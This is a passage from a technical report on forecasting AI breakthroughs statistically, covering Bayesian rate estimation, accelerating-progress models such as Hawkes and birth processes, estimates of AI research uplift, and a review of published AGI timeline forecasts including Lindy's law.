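A Bayesian forecaster gives each possible rate a probability before looking at the data (the prior) and then updates these probabilities (the posterior). For the constant-rate model, a gamma distribution is a convenient prior. With parameters a and b, it gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Multiplying this by the likelihood of n breakthroughs in T years gives the posterior:

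λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λⁿ e^(−Tλ) = λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *n* and *b* + *T*. The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen *a* breakthroughs in *b* years.

Forecasters who want the prior to have little influence usually set b to zero and choose a small a. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice derived from how much information the data can provide about the rate, has a = 0.5. The posterior for the running example is then Gamma(3.5, 16). Its mean is 3.5/16, or about 0.22 a year, and the rate has a 95% probability of being between 0.05 and 0.50. Unlike the exact interval, this interval gives a probability for the rate itself, but it depends on the prior.

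To forecast the number of breakthroughs in the next t years, the forecaster calculates the Poisson probabilities for every possible rate and averages them, with the posterior probabilities as weights. As Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, show, the result is a negative binomial distribution. It is easiest to calculate one step at a time, where P(j) is the probability of exactly j breakthroughs:

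P(0) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a+n)

P(j + 1) = P(j) × (a + n + j)/(j + 1) × t/(b + T + t)

For the next ten years of the running example, P(0) = (16/26)^3.5 ≈ 0.183, and P(1) = 0.183 × 3.5 × 10/26 ≈ 0.246. The table compares these results with a forecast that simply uses λ = 3/16 as if it were the true rate:

| Breakthroughs in the next ten years | Single best rate | Averaged over rates (Jeffreys prior) |
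|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| 5 or more | 4.2% | 11.4% |

Averaging over rates raises the probability of a decade with no breakthroughs and of a decade with many, nearly tripling the probability of five or more breakthroughs.

The same averaging gives the waiting time. If the rate is known, the wait for the k-th breakthrough is a gamma variable divided by λ. In the posterior, λ is itself a gamma variable divided by b + T. The ratio of two independent gamma variables has a beta-prime distribution, so the waiting time is b + T years multiplied by a beta-prime variable with parameters k and a + n. Its mean is:

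mean wait = k(b + T) / (a + n − 1)

With the Jeffreys prior, the mean wait for k breakthroughs is 16k/2.5 years, or 6.4 years per breakthrough, compared with 5.3 years at the single best rate. The mean wait is longer even though the average rate is also higher, at 0.22 a year instead of 0.19, because slow rates produce very long waits. If the rate were equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 a year, the average rate would be 0.2, which corresponds to a wait of five years. But the wait would average ten years at the slow rate and 3.3 at the fast one, for a mean of 6.7.

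### How much the prior matters

Sevilla and Erdil start from a different prior, proportional to 1/λ, which corresponds to a = 0 and b = 0. They chose it because it does not depend on the unit of time, unlike the older approach, Laplace's rule of succession. That rule treats each period as a trial and estimates the chance of success in the next one as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). After a decade without an earthquake, it gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade if each trial is a decade, but only 11/21, or 52%, if each trial is a year.

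In their final recommendation, Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary event to the count, mainly so that the rule still works when nothing has happened yet. This is the same as setting a = 1, which makes every rate equally likely in advance. The choice makes a noticeable difference to the wait for the next breakthrough in the running example:

| Method | Mean wait (years) | Median wait (years) | 10% chance of waiting longer than | 1% chance of waiting longer than |
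|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best rate | 5.3 | 3.7 | 12.3 years | 24.6 years |
| Prior with a = 0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 18.5 years | 58.3 years |
| Jeffreys prior, a = 0.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 14.9 years | 43.6 years |
| One imaginary event, a = 1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 12.5 years | 34.6 years |

The medians are within 14 months of each other, but the upper tails, which represent long waits, differ a lot. With three breakthroughs, the data largely determine the middle of the forecast, and the prior has much more influence on the tail.

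The Jeffreys prior has some theoretical support. A forecast is well calibrated if, over many uses, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, prove that the Jeffreys prior minimises an overall measure of miscalibration in models with one unknown parameter. But the proof is for large samples of continuous measurements, so it does not cover a count of three breakthroughs. The Jeffreys prior also depends on how the data were collected. It has a = 0.5 for a count over a fixed period and a = 0 for a fixed number of exponential gaps. The running example ends at a fixed date, so a = 0.5 is the better match.

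A forecaster with other evidence can use a stronger prior. Suppose she expects one breakthrough every 20 years and gives this view the weight of a single breakthrough, so that a = 1 and b = 20. The mean wait is then 36/3, or 12 years. If she gives it the weight of ten breakthroughs in 200 years, the mean wait is 216/12, or 18 years, and Alexander's three breakthroughs have little effect. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI also depends heavily on the prior. According to Epoch AI, its most important input is the chance of success in the first year of AI research, which Davidson based on a subjective selection of other technologies and mathematical problems.

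### Why a single rate looks too certain

A plug-in forecast treats the best estimate of an unknown rate as if it were the true rate. It accounts for randomness in when breakthroughs happen, but not for the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Its standard deviation for the wait until the next breakthrough is 5.3 years, compared with 9.8 years when the forecaster averages over possible rates using the Jeffreys prior.

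*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a study of how to predict severe ocean storms, found the same problem in simulated data, where plug-in forecasts were too narrow and underpredicted the largest values.

The problem gets worse with longer forecasts, because an error in the rate affects every year. The two methods nearly agree for the coming year, giving a 17% chance of a breakthrough with the plug-in rate and 19% with the Jeffreys prior. But the chance of none in the next 30 years is 0.4% with the plug-in rate and 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior, about seven times as high. Tian and colleagues do not recommend the plug-in method for Poisson counts because it is reliable only when the forecast period is short compared with the period that supplied the data. Forecasts of AGI rarely meet that condition. At the plug-in rate, three more breakthroughs would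 take 16 years on average, as long as the whole observation window.

Averaging over rates still requires a reasonably long observation period. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when this period is much shorter than the forecast period. A forecast for 2060 based on the four years since 2022 would depend mostly on the prior.

### Checks on a short list

Under the model, the gaps between breakthroughs follow an exponential distribution, which a forecaster can check. The three breakthroughs in the running example divide the 16-year window into stretches of seven, five, two and two years. If three breakthroughs fall at random in 16 years, there is a 30% chance that the longest stretch is seven years or less, so these dates are unremarkable.

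However, this check could hardly have failed. At the usual 5% level, the dates would look suspiciously uneven only if they included a stretch of more than 12.3 years without a breakthrough, and suspiciously even only if no such stretch lasted more than about 5.5 years. Many processes that are not random at all would produce a longest stretch between those limits.

Another check is to leave out one breakthrough and see how much the estimate changes. It doesn't matter which one, because the estimate depends only on the count. Dropping one of the three leaves two in 16 years, a mean gap of eight years. Adding one that Alexander missed would make four, a mean gap of four years. A single disputed entry can therefore change the mean gap by as much as half, though both results are well inside the 95% interval of 2 to 26 years.

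The most direct check is to fit the model to the early part of the list and compare its forecast with what happened next. At the 2022 breakthrough, a forecaster would have counted two since 2010, or one every six years. The next came after two years, which was quicker than expected but not surprising, because the model with a Jeffreys prior would have given a 32% chance of a breakthrough within that time.

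Refitting the model at an earlier date gives it more to predict. At the 2017 breakthrough, the count was one in seven years. With a Jeffreys prior, the model would have predicted an average of 1.9 breakthroughs over the following nine years, and there were two. However, the forecast was too vague to deserve much credit. It gave a probability of only 17% to exactly two breakthroughs, compared with 29% to none and 29% to three or more. Only a count of seven or more would have been surprising at the 5% level.

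These refits also rely on hindsight, because they use Alexander's 2026 list. A forecaster at the start of 2017, before the transformer appeared, would have counted no breakthroughs since 2010. The maximum-likelihood rate would have been 0/7, and a plug-in forecast would have given any further breakthrough a probability of zero. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) gives a similar example with trials that can succeed or fail. If every trial so far has failed, a plug-in forecast predicts only failures, which is the worst possible forecast when success is more likely than failure.

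Three breakthroughs followed between 2017 and 2026. Because there were no earlier ones to count, the probability of at least three depends almost entirely on the prior. It is 7% with the Jeffreys prior and 18% with one imaginary event. With a = 0 the forecast is unusable, because Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives a breakthrough zero probability.

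## Whether breakthroughs are speeding up

The gaps between breakthroughs in the running example shrink from seven years to five and then to two. If breakthroughs really are speeding up, one every 5.3 years is too slow a rate to use in a forecast. Instead of assuming a steady rate, a forecaster can let the rate depend on research inputs, such as the number of researchers, or let each breakthrough raise the chance of the next one, either for a while or permanently. The results for the running example and the small illustrations of each model are this report's own calculations.

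### A rate that follows research inputs

If breakthroughs come from research, their rate should depend on how much research people do. Let R(t) be the number of researchers, or the amount of computing power, in year t. The simplest version of the model is:

λ(t) = c R(t)^p

The constant c converts research effort into breakthroughs. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of breakthroughs if p is 1, but raises it by less if p is below 1, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

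Breakthroughs still arrive independently, so the formula for the chance of k breakthroughs stays the same, except that the sum of the changing rate over the whole period replaces λt as the expected number. If the rate starts at 0.25 a year and doubles every five years, the expected number in ten years is 5.4, compared with 2.5 at a constant rate, and the chance of at least three rises from 46% to 91%.

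The forecaster has to estimate two numbers, c and p, from the list of breakthroughs, and also needs past figures and a projection for R. If the past figures or projection for R aren't available, the forecaster can assume that effort grows by a steady percentage each year. The rate is then λ₀e^(gt), which also has two unknowns, the starting rate λ₀ and its growth rate g.

This version leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents an equation from the economist Charles Jones that includes it:

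dA/dt = δ L^p A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^p A^(−β). If every breakthrough multiplies A by the same factor, the breakthrough rate is proportional to this growth rate. With β close to 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each breakthrough that doubles A would roughly halve the breakthrough rate.

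### Breakthroughs that trigger others

One breakthrough can also make others more likely for a few years, as researchers try out what it makes possible. The usual model for this is a Hawkes process, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, call its key property self-excitation. In its most common form, the rate is:

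λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−γ(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over all past breakthroughs, and tᵢ is the date of each. Breakthroughs arrive at a background rate μ even if nothing has happened recently. Each one immediately raises the rate by α, and this increase fades at a speed set by γ. On average, a breakthrough directly triggers α/γ others. This number is the branching ratio, η. If η is below 1, the chains of follow-up breakthroughs die out, and the long-run average rate is μ/(1 − η).

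For example, let μ be 0.094, α 0.25 and γ 0.5. The branching ratio is then 0.5, so half of all breakthroughs are follow-ups, and the long-run rate is 0.19 a year, as in the running example. But the breakthroughs come in clusters with long gaps between them. With the dates in the running example, this model gives a 30% chance of no breakthroughs in the next ten years, compared with 15% in the constant-rate model.

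The wait for k breakthroughs in a Hawkes process has no simple formula, so forecasters usually simulate it. For large k, the average wait is about the same as in a constant-rate model with the same long-run rate, but the standard deviation is 1/(1 − η) times as large, or twice as large in this example, which makes the forecast less certain. Forecasters must also estimate three parameters, μ, α and γ, from a short list of breakthroughs.

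### Breakthroughs that raise the rate permanently

In a birth process, the effect of a breakthrough never fades. The version that matters here multiplies the rate by the same factor, ρ, each time. After n breakthroughs, the rate is:

λₙ = q₀ρⁿ

Its two unknowns are the starting rate q₀ and the factor ρ. If ρ is 1, the rate is constant. If the current rate is q, the average wait for k more breakthroughs is:

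mean wait = (1/q) × (1 + 1/ρ + 1/ρ² + … + 1/ρ^(k−1))

If breakthroughs currently occur at a rate of 0.25 a year and each one multiplies the rate by 1.31, three breakthroughs take 9.4 years on average, compared with 12 years at a constant rate.

If ρ is above 1, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, 17 years on average in this example. Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. It also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

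Nobody expects progress to become infinite. Ord shows that this would require the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, but training a new model or building a faster chip always takes some time. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which any fixed delay between finding an idea and deploying it prevents infinite progress. They also cite a 1960 paper in which an accelerating curve, fitted to two millennia of world population, reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

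The infinite total hardly matters when the threshold is three breakthroughs, because the forecast uses only the first three waiting times. It becomes a problem when a forecaster sets the threshold at dozens of small breakthroughs and assumes the rate keeps rising through all of them.

### Fitting the models to three dates

The running example gives very different answers depending on how the rate is allowed to change. The table uses the best-fitting version of each model and assumes steady growth in research effort for the input-driven model.

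| Model | Numbers to estimate | Best fit | Median wait for three more breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 0.19 a year | 14.3 years |
| Steady growth in inputs | 2 | Rate doubles every 4.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Hawkes process | 3 | No self-excitation | 14.3 years |
| Birth process | 2 | Each breakthrough raises the rate by 6% | 12.0 years |

In the steady-growth model, the rate rises from 0.04 breakthroughs a year in 2010 to 0.51 in 2026, so three more take only about four years. The observed dates are about twice as probable under this model as under the constant-rate model. This is weak evidence for growth, especially since the growth model has an extra parameter to adjust. If three breakthroughs fell at random in the 16 years, their average date would be at least this late 14% of the time. The 95% interval for the trend runs from a rate that halves every 6.4 years to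 one that doubles every 17 months.

The commenter on Newman's post dated the same three advances differently. With those dates, the best-fitting rate of breakthroughs doubles every 22 years instead of every 4.5, and the median wait for three more breakthroughs is 9.6 years.

The birth process shows much less acceleration because its rate can rise only when a breakthrough happens. The rate must stay flat for the seven years before the transformer, and it is at its highest so far during two later years without a breakthrough. If a forecaster left out those two years, the best fit would have each breakthrough raise the rate by 87% instead of 6%, and the mean wait for three more breakthroughs would fall from 13.4 years to 2.2.

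The dates do not support a Hawkes process. For any effect that halves in less than about 13 years, the best fit sets α to zero, which leaves the constant-rate model. Self-excitation may still be real, but these three dates do not look clustered. Laub and colleagues cite a warning that when the likelihood is nearly flat around its maximum, as it often is with little data, fitting software can have trouble converging, and its results may depend on arbitrary starting values.

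### Why large steps make dates less certain

Li and colleagues study a birth process in which AI does all the research on AI software. In Jones's equation, L is then proportional to A, since better software has the same effect as more researchers. The rate at which ideas arrive is proportional to A^(p−β), so it rises with A if p is larger than β. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for p and 1.01 for β. With these values, an idea that doubles A multiplies the rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.

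They set the initial pace so that software quality doubles every 4.5 months, then calculate when the model reaches infinite progress. They treat this date as a property of the idealised equation and do not link it to a particular AI capability. Every row of the table starts at the same average pace, and only the size of each idea differs.

| Each idea multiplies software quality by | Mean time (months) | 5% chance of being earlier than | 5% chance of being later than |
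|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 |

With many small ideas, short and long waits largely cancel out, so the date is predictable to within a couple of months. With a few large ideas, one slow discovery can delay everything. Large ideas also make very early dates more likely, because a single lucky find achieves so much. The chance of reaching the end within a year is 0.7% when each idea is a 10% improvement and 20% when each is a tenfold one. This comparison of early dates depends on the method used to match the starting pace, but large ideas give a wider relative spread of dates regardless of that method.

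A list of major breakthroughs such as Alexander's is at the end of this range where progress comes in a few large steps. The real spread would probably be wider still, because ideas differ in size, and Li and colleagues prove that for a given average date, the date is most predictable when all ideas are the same size. If the remaining time was uncertain by about a third at the start, it is still uncertain by about a third when only months are left. Li and colleagues say that all these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

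### How many breakthroughs it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also calculate how many events an observer must see to distinguish a constant rate from one that rises with each event. They consider the easiest case, in which the observer knows the starting rate and exactly how much each event would raise it, sees every event as it happens, and makes one decision after the n-th. The chance of mistaking a constant rate for a rising one and the chance of the opposite mistake must each be at most α.

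Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the rate per event, so that ℓ = ln ρ. When ℓ is small, the number of events required is approximately:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% error, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. The exponent is −2/3 because later events are much more informative than earlier ones. After k events, the two possible rates differ by kℓ on a log scale, and the evidence from the next wait grows roughly with the square of that difference. Over n events, these squares add up to a total proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer needs this total to reach a fixed level, so the required n is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

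If each event raises the rate by about 10%, then ℓ = 0.1 and the formula gives 3.19 × 4.64 = 14.8, or about 15 events. For the ideas that double software quality, ℓ = 0.27 and the formula gives 3.19 × 2.39 = 7.6, or about 8 events.

The paper also proves upper and lower bounds that hold for every value of ℓ, along with exact numbers for a few cases. At 5% error, the bounds work out as follows:

| ℓ | Approximate formula | Proven lower bound | Proven upper bound | Exact minimum in the paper |
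|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 29 | – | – | 30 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 10 | 27 | – |
| 0.27 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 9 |

The formula's result is slightly too low where the paper gives an exact answer, so the true minimum for ℓ = 0.1 is probably a little above 15.

The running example's three breakthroughs would be enough at the same error level only if each multiplied the rate by about 5.4. At the example's average rate, nine breakthroughs would take 48 years and 15 would take 80.

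Unlike this ideal observer, real forecasters don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues expect that this multiplies the number of events needed by about 1.59, though they have not proved it. That would mean about 24 events for ℓ = 0.1. If forecasters also don't know the size of the increase in the rate, and it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of events is enough.

Even the ideal observer may detect acceleration too late. When each idea doubles software quality, the ninth arrives after 17.3 months on average, leaving an average of only 1.7 months in the model. When each idea improves quality by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, but they arrive within 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months. A long list of small advances is much better for detecting acceleration, if someone can record them all consistently.

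A short list cannot settle whether breakthroughs are speeding up, so forecasters have to rely on other evidence about research.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing forces. AI systems that do AI research speed up progress, which produces systems that are better at research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The paper calibrates its model by comparing the pace of software progress with growth in the number of people needed to sustain it.

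In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the objection that the next paradigm will be harder to find than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will add to their number, so he expects the next advances to come sooner than past gaps suggest.

Jones's equation supports the reply under certain conditions. Suppose the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage each year. If breakthroughs come too quickly, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the breakthrough rate falls. The opposite happens if they come too slowly. In the long run, the rate settles at a constant level proportional to the workforce's growth rate. If the workforce stopped growing, breakthroughs would become steadily rarer.

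This is a better reason to use the constant-rate model than its simplicity. The model only requires the number of researchers to grow by a steady percentage, not to stay the same in every period. But if the number of researchers has recently grown much faster than before, the average rate of breakthroughs since 2010 probably underestimates today's rate.

AI researchers would then cause lasting acceleration if p is larger than β, but not otherwise. Ord describes p as at most 1, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With β at 1.01, that would rule out acceleration from this feedback alone. Chan and colleagues estimate p at 1.40, which implies the opposite. Li and colleagues cite a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for p/β, so existing estimates allow either result.

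Breakthroughs can also appear to speed up while progress slows down. In a thought experiment called "Zeno's breakthrough", each discovery contributes half as much as the one before, but the gaps between discoveries keep shrinking:

| Discovery | Date (years) | Gap (years) | Contribution | Progress per year during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
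| 3 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.20 | 1/16 | 0.31 |

The number of discoveries grows ever faster, but their contributions add up to less than 2 units of progress however long the sequence continues, so they never reach a milestone that needs 3.

One answer is that such small contributions soon stop counting as breakthroughs. If a list-maker counts only contributions of at least 1/16, the list ends with the fifth discovery. But this doesn't help a forecaster much, because the list shows only acceleration until it suddenly ends. A list-maker may also lower the standard to include the sixth discovery, especially if each contribution is 1% smaller than the last instead of half as large.

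The same could be true of Alexander's list. The gaps between breakthroughs have shortened since 2017, but nobody has measured whether chain of thought was as large an advance as the transformer. If it was smaller, the shorter gap before it is weaker evidence that research has sped up.

### How much AI speeds up research

By late 2026 several groups had estimated how much AI already speeds up AI research. The August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, covers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at leading AI companies. An internal Anthropic survey in April had a geometric mean of 4, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. Employees may overestimate the benefit, and METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of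 the forecasters, gave a median estimate of 2 and estimated that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles about every five months.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also have to choose problems, wait for experiments and interpret the results. A more direct estimate appeared in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

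If that factor applied to breakthroughs, the rate in the running example would rise from 0.19 to 0.32 a year, and the mean wait for three more would fall from 16 years to 9.4. The dates of past breakthroughs would show little of this speed-up, because nearly all of the observation window predates AI doing much research. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate has to add it to the model separately.

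But METR estimated the overall pace of AI progress, which could double through many small improvements without any additional breakthroughs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring the skill that breakthroughs require. It tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The model proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, carried it out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

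The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. This is strong evidence that AI is rapidly getting better at this kind of research.

It is weaker evidence that breakthroughs will come faster. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Because the models were given their tasks, the test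 did not measure how well they choose problems worth solving.

To check whether the models had come up with anything new, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. Better submissions more often combined existing techniques or changed one of them, but none contained a new structural component. About 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs didn't contain one either. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that the models have improved mainly at tuning and adapting existing methods, and that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

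The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined existing components and 8% modified one. A few days of work on a fixed problem is probably too little time for anyone to invent something, so the lack of an invention is weak evidence about whether AI could find the next transformer. For now, a forecaster has good evidence that AI speeds up experiments but much less evidence about how far it raises λ.

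## Forecasts that have been made this way

Four published forecasts come close to a breakthrough count. In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, compiled a timeline of the insights behind modern AI and built an interactive forecast on it. The timeline goes back to China's Han dynasty, according to *More Insight Timelines*. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated every year of AI research as an attempt that could have produced AGI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, used an uncertain number of breakthroughs to build a range of arrival dates for an economic model. In May 2026, Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten how long one more paradigm would take to arrive.

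| Forecast | Unit | Source of the rate | Source of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group | Major insights in the history of AI | The pace of past insights | The user's guess at the share already found | A date for each guess |
| Davidson | Years, research effort or computing power spent without reaching AGI | Analogies with other technologies, lowered after each failure | One success, by assumption | 8% chance of AGI by 2036 |
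| Maresca | Monthly attempts at a breakthrough | A fit to existing forecasts | A range of possible numbers | Smoothed versions of two existing forecasts |
| Alexander | Years since the last comparable paradigm | Lindy's law | One, by assumption | Median of 2035 or 2042 |

None of the four forecasts takes all three steps of estimating a rate from a public list, arguing for a threshold and then checking the date against a crowd forecast. No other published forecast seems to either. The headline results are the forecasters' own, but the worked examples below, including all figures for the running example, were calculated for this report.

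### A list and a guess at what is missing

*What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML* describes the Median Group's list as an attempt to include every conceptual breakthrough in AI above a certain significance. The user of the interactive model enters one number, the percentage of all AI discoveries that researchers have already made, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

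A later version defines an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets AI do more without using more resources. This definition excludes growth in computing power. The transformer qualifies easily, but test-time compute is harder to classify because it improves answers by using more computation.

The core of such a model fits in one line if insights arrive at a steady pace. A Metaculus question linked to the list asked whether its growth would remain linear in 2019, which suggests that it had been roughly steady until then. Suppose researchers have found N insights in T years, and these are a share f of all the insights needed. The total is N/f, so N(1 − f)/f are missing. At N/T a year, finding them takes:

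wait = T × (1 − f)/f

The number of insights, N, cancels out. A list-maker who counts twice as many advances in every period gets the same date, as long as the guess at f stays the same. The starting date does not cancel out:

| Share already found | Wait if the list starts in 2010 | Wait if the list starts in 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48 years | 210 years |
| 50% | 16 years | 70 years |
| 75% | 5.3 years | 23 years |
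| 90% | 1.8 years | 7.8 years |

If a list starts in the Han dynasty and we guess that 50% of the insights have been found, the average pace over the whole list would put the last insight about two thousand years away. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the pace from the modern part of the list.

A percentage may be easier to guess than a number of breakthroughs, but both express the same unknown. In the running example, where three breakthroughs have been found, 50% means three remain and 75% means one remains. A record of past insights can't show which percentage is right, because it doesn't include the missing ones.

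Other lists assume that the pace increases. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* repeats an observation from 2003 that each major breakthrough in computer science comes roughly twice as fast as the one before. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage conceived a program-controlled computer about two centuries later, between 1834 and 1840. About a century after that, from 1931 to 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing laid the foundations of theoretical computer science and Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computers.

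This is a birth process in which each breakthrough doubles the rate. If the next gaps are 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, they add up to 100 years, and the infinite series ends between 2031 and 2041. But the rule is based on two gaps between three events, and there are many ways to choose three events from four centuries of computing.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a longer list of 14 major historical milestones, ending with AI in 2023. The paper estimates how much each milestone added to complexity and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first and later levels off. A milestone's contribution is known only once the next milestone has a date, so the paper reads AI's contribution off the curve and converts it into a date for the 15th milestone. AI's fitted contribution is almost the same whether the curve uses all recorded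 milestones (0.0350) or only the major ones (0.0363). However, the method dates the next milestone without identifying it, so the result is a forecast of AGI only if one already assumes that AGI comes next.

### Lindy's law

Alexander's forecast depends on how different AGI will be from today's systems. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning, which seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. The prominent sceptics Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the mistake is relying on language models. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning without being language models, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore assumes that AGI will require one new paradigm, either as revolutionary as the transformer or as revolutionary as deep learning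 itself.

To estimate the date, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and deep learning was sixteen, which suggests nine more years before an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen before one as big as deep learning. Alexander puts the 25th percentiles for these waits at three and five years.

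These numbers follow from one assumption, that the present is an arbitrary moment in the gap between two paradigms. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed and t are still to come, this share is T/(T + t). The wait is longer than t years whenever the share is smaller than that, so:

P(wait > t) = T/(T + t)

The probability is one half at t = T, the median, and three quarters at t = T/3, the 25th percentile.

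| Chance that the advance has arrived | Formula | As big as the transformer (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | T/9 | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | T/3 | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | T | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 3T | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 9T | 81 years | 144 years |

The chance of a very long wait shrinks so slowly, in proportion to 1/t, that the mean wait is infinite. Li and colleagues find the same kind of tail in their model of accelerating research, but there it comes from uncertainty about how far the growth exponent lies above the critical value at which runaway progress begins. This uncertainty makes the mean wait infinite even when runaway progress is certain to happen eventually. A forecaster who uses either model has to report a median rather than a mean.

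Lindy's law is closely related to the Median Group's model. If a user has no idea what share f of the insights researchers have found, and so treats every value of f as equally likely, the wait T(1 − f)/f has exactly the distribution in the table. The law also matches the constant-rate model with an unknown rate if the forecaster has seen no breakthroughs since the window opened and adds one imaginary breakthrough to the count.

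In that second match, the law uses only the time since the last paradigm and ignores all the earlier gaps. On Alexander's list, deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron. If both were revolutions of the same size, there has been one revolution in the 59 years since 1967. Adding the same imaginary breakthrough gives a median wait of 24 years for the next one and a 25th percentile of nine, instead of the law's 16 and five. For the transformer, counting the earlier gap shortens the wait, because deep learning preceded it by only seven years. One revolution in 16 years gives a median of 6.6 years and a 25th percentile of 2.5.

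The law also leaves out everything else a forecaster knows. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the example of a building that has stood for about a month, which nobody would expect to come down after another month because buildings usually stand for many years. The law works only when the time something has lasted is the main reason to expect it to continue. With AI paradigms, a forecaster also knows that the number of researchers has grown rapidly, so Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

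Alexander does not expect another delay like the one between the transformer and ChatGPT, because laboratories now have the computing power. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, Alexander expects that any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain. This argument covers computing power but not further discoveries. Alexander's own list has a separate entry for RLHF and chatbots in 2022, so the transformer needed at least one more breakthrough before it led to ChatGPT. If the next paradigm also needs one more, the threshold is two breakthroughs.

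Alexander's main conclusion is that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. The earlier gap supports this estimate for an advance the size of the transformer, but for one the size of deep learning, it moves the date by which the chance reaches 25% from 2031 to 2035.

### Every year as a trial

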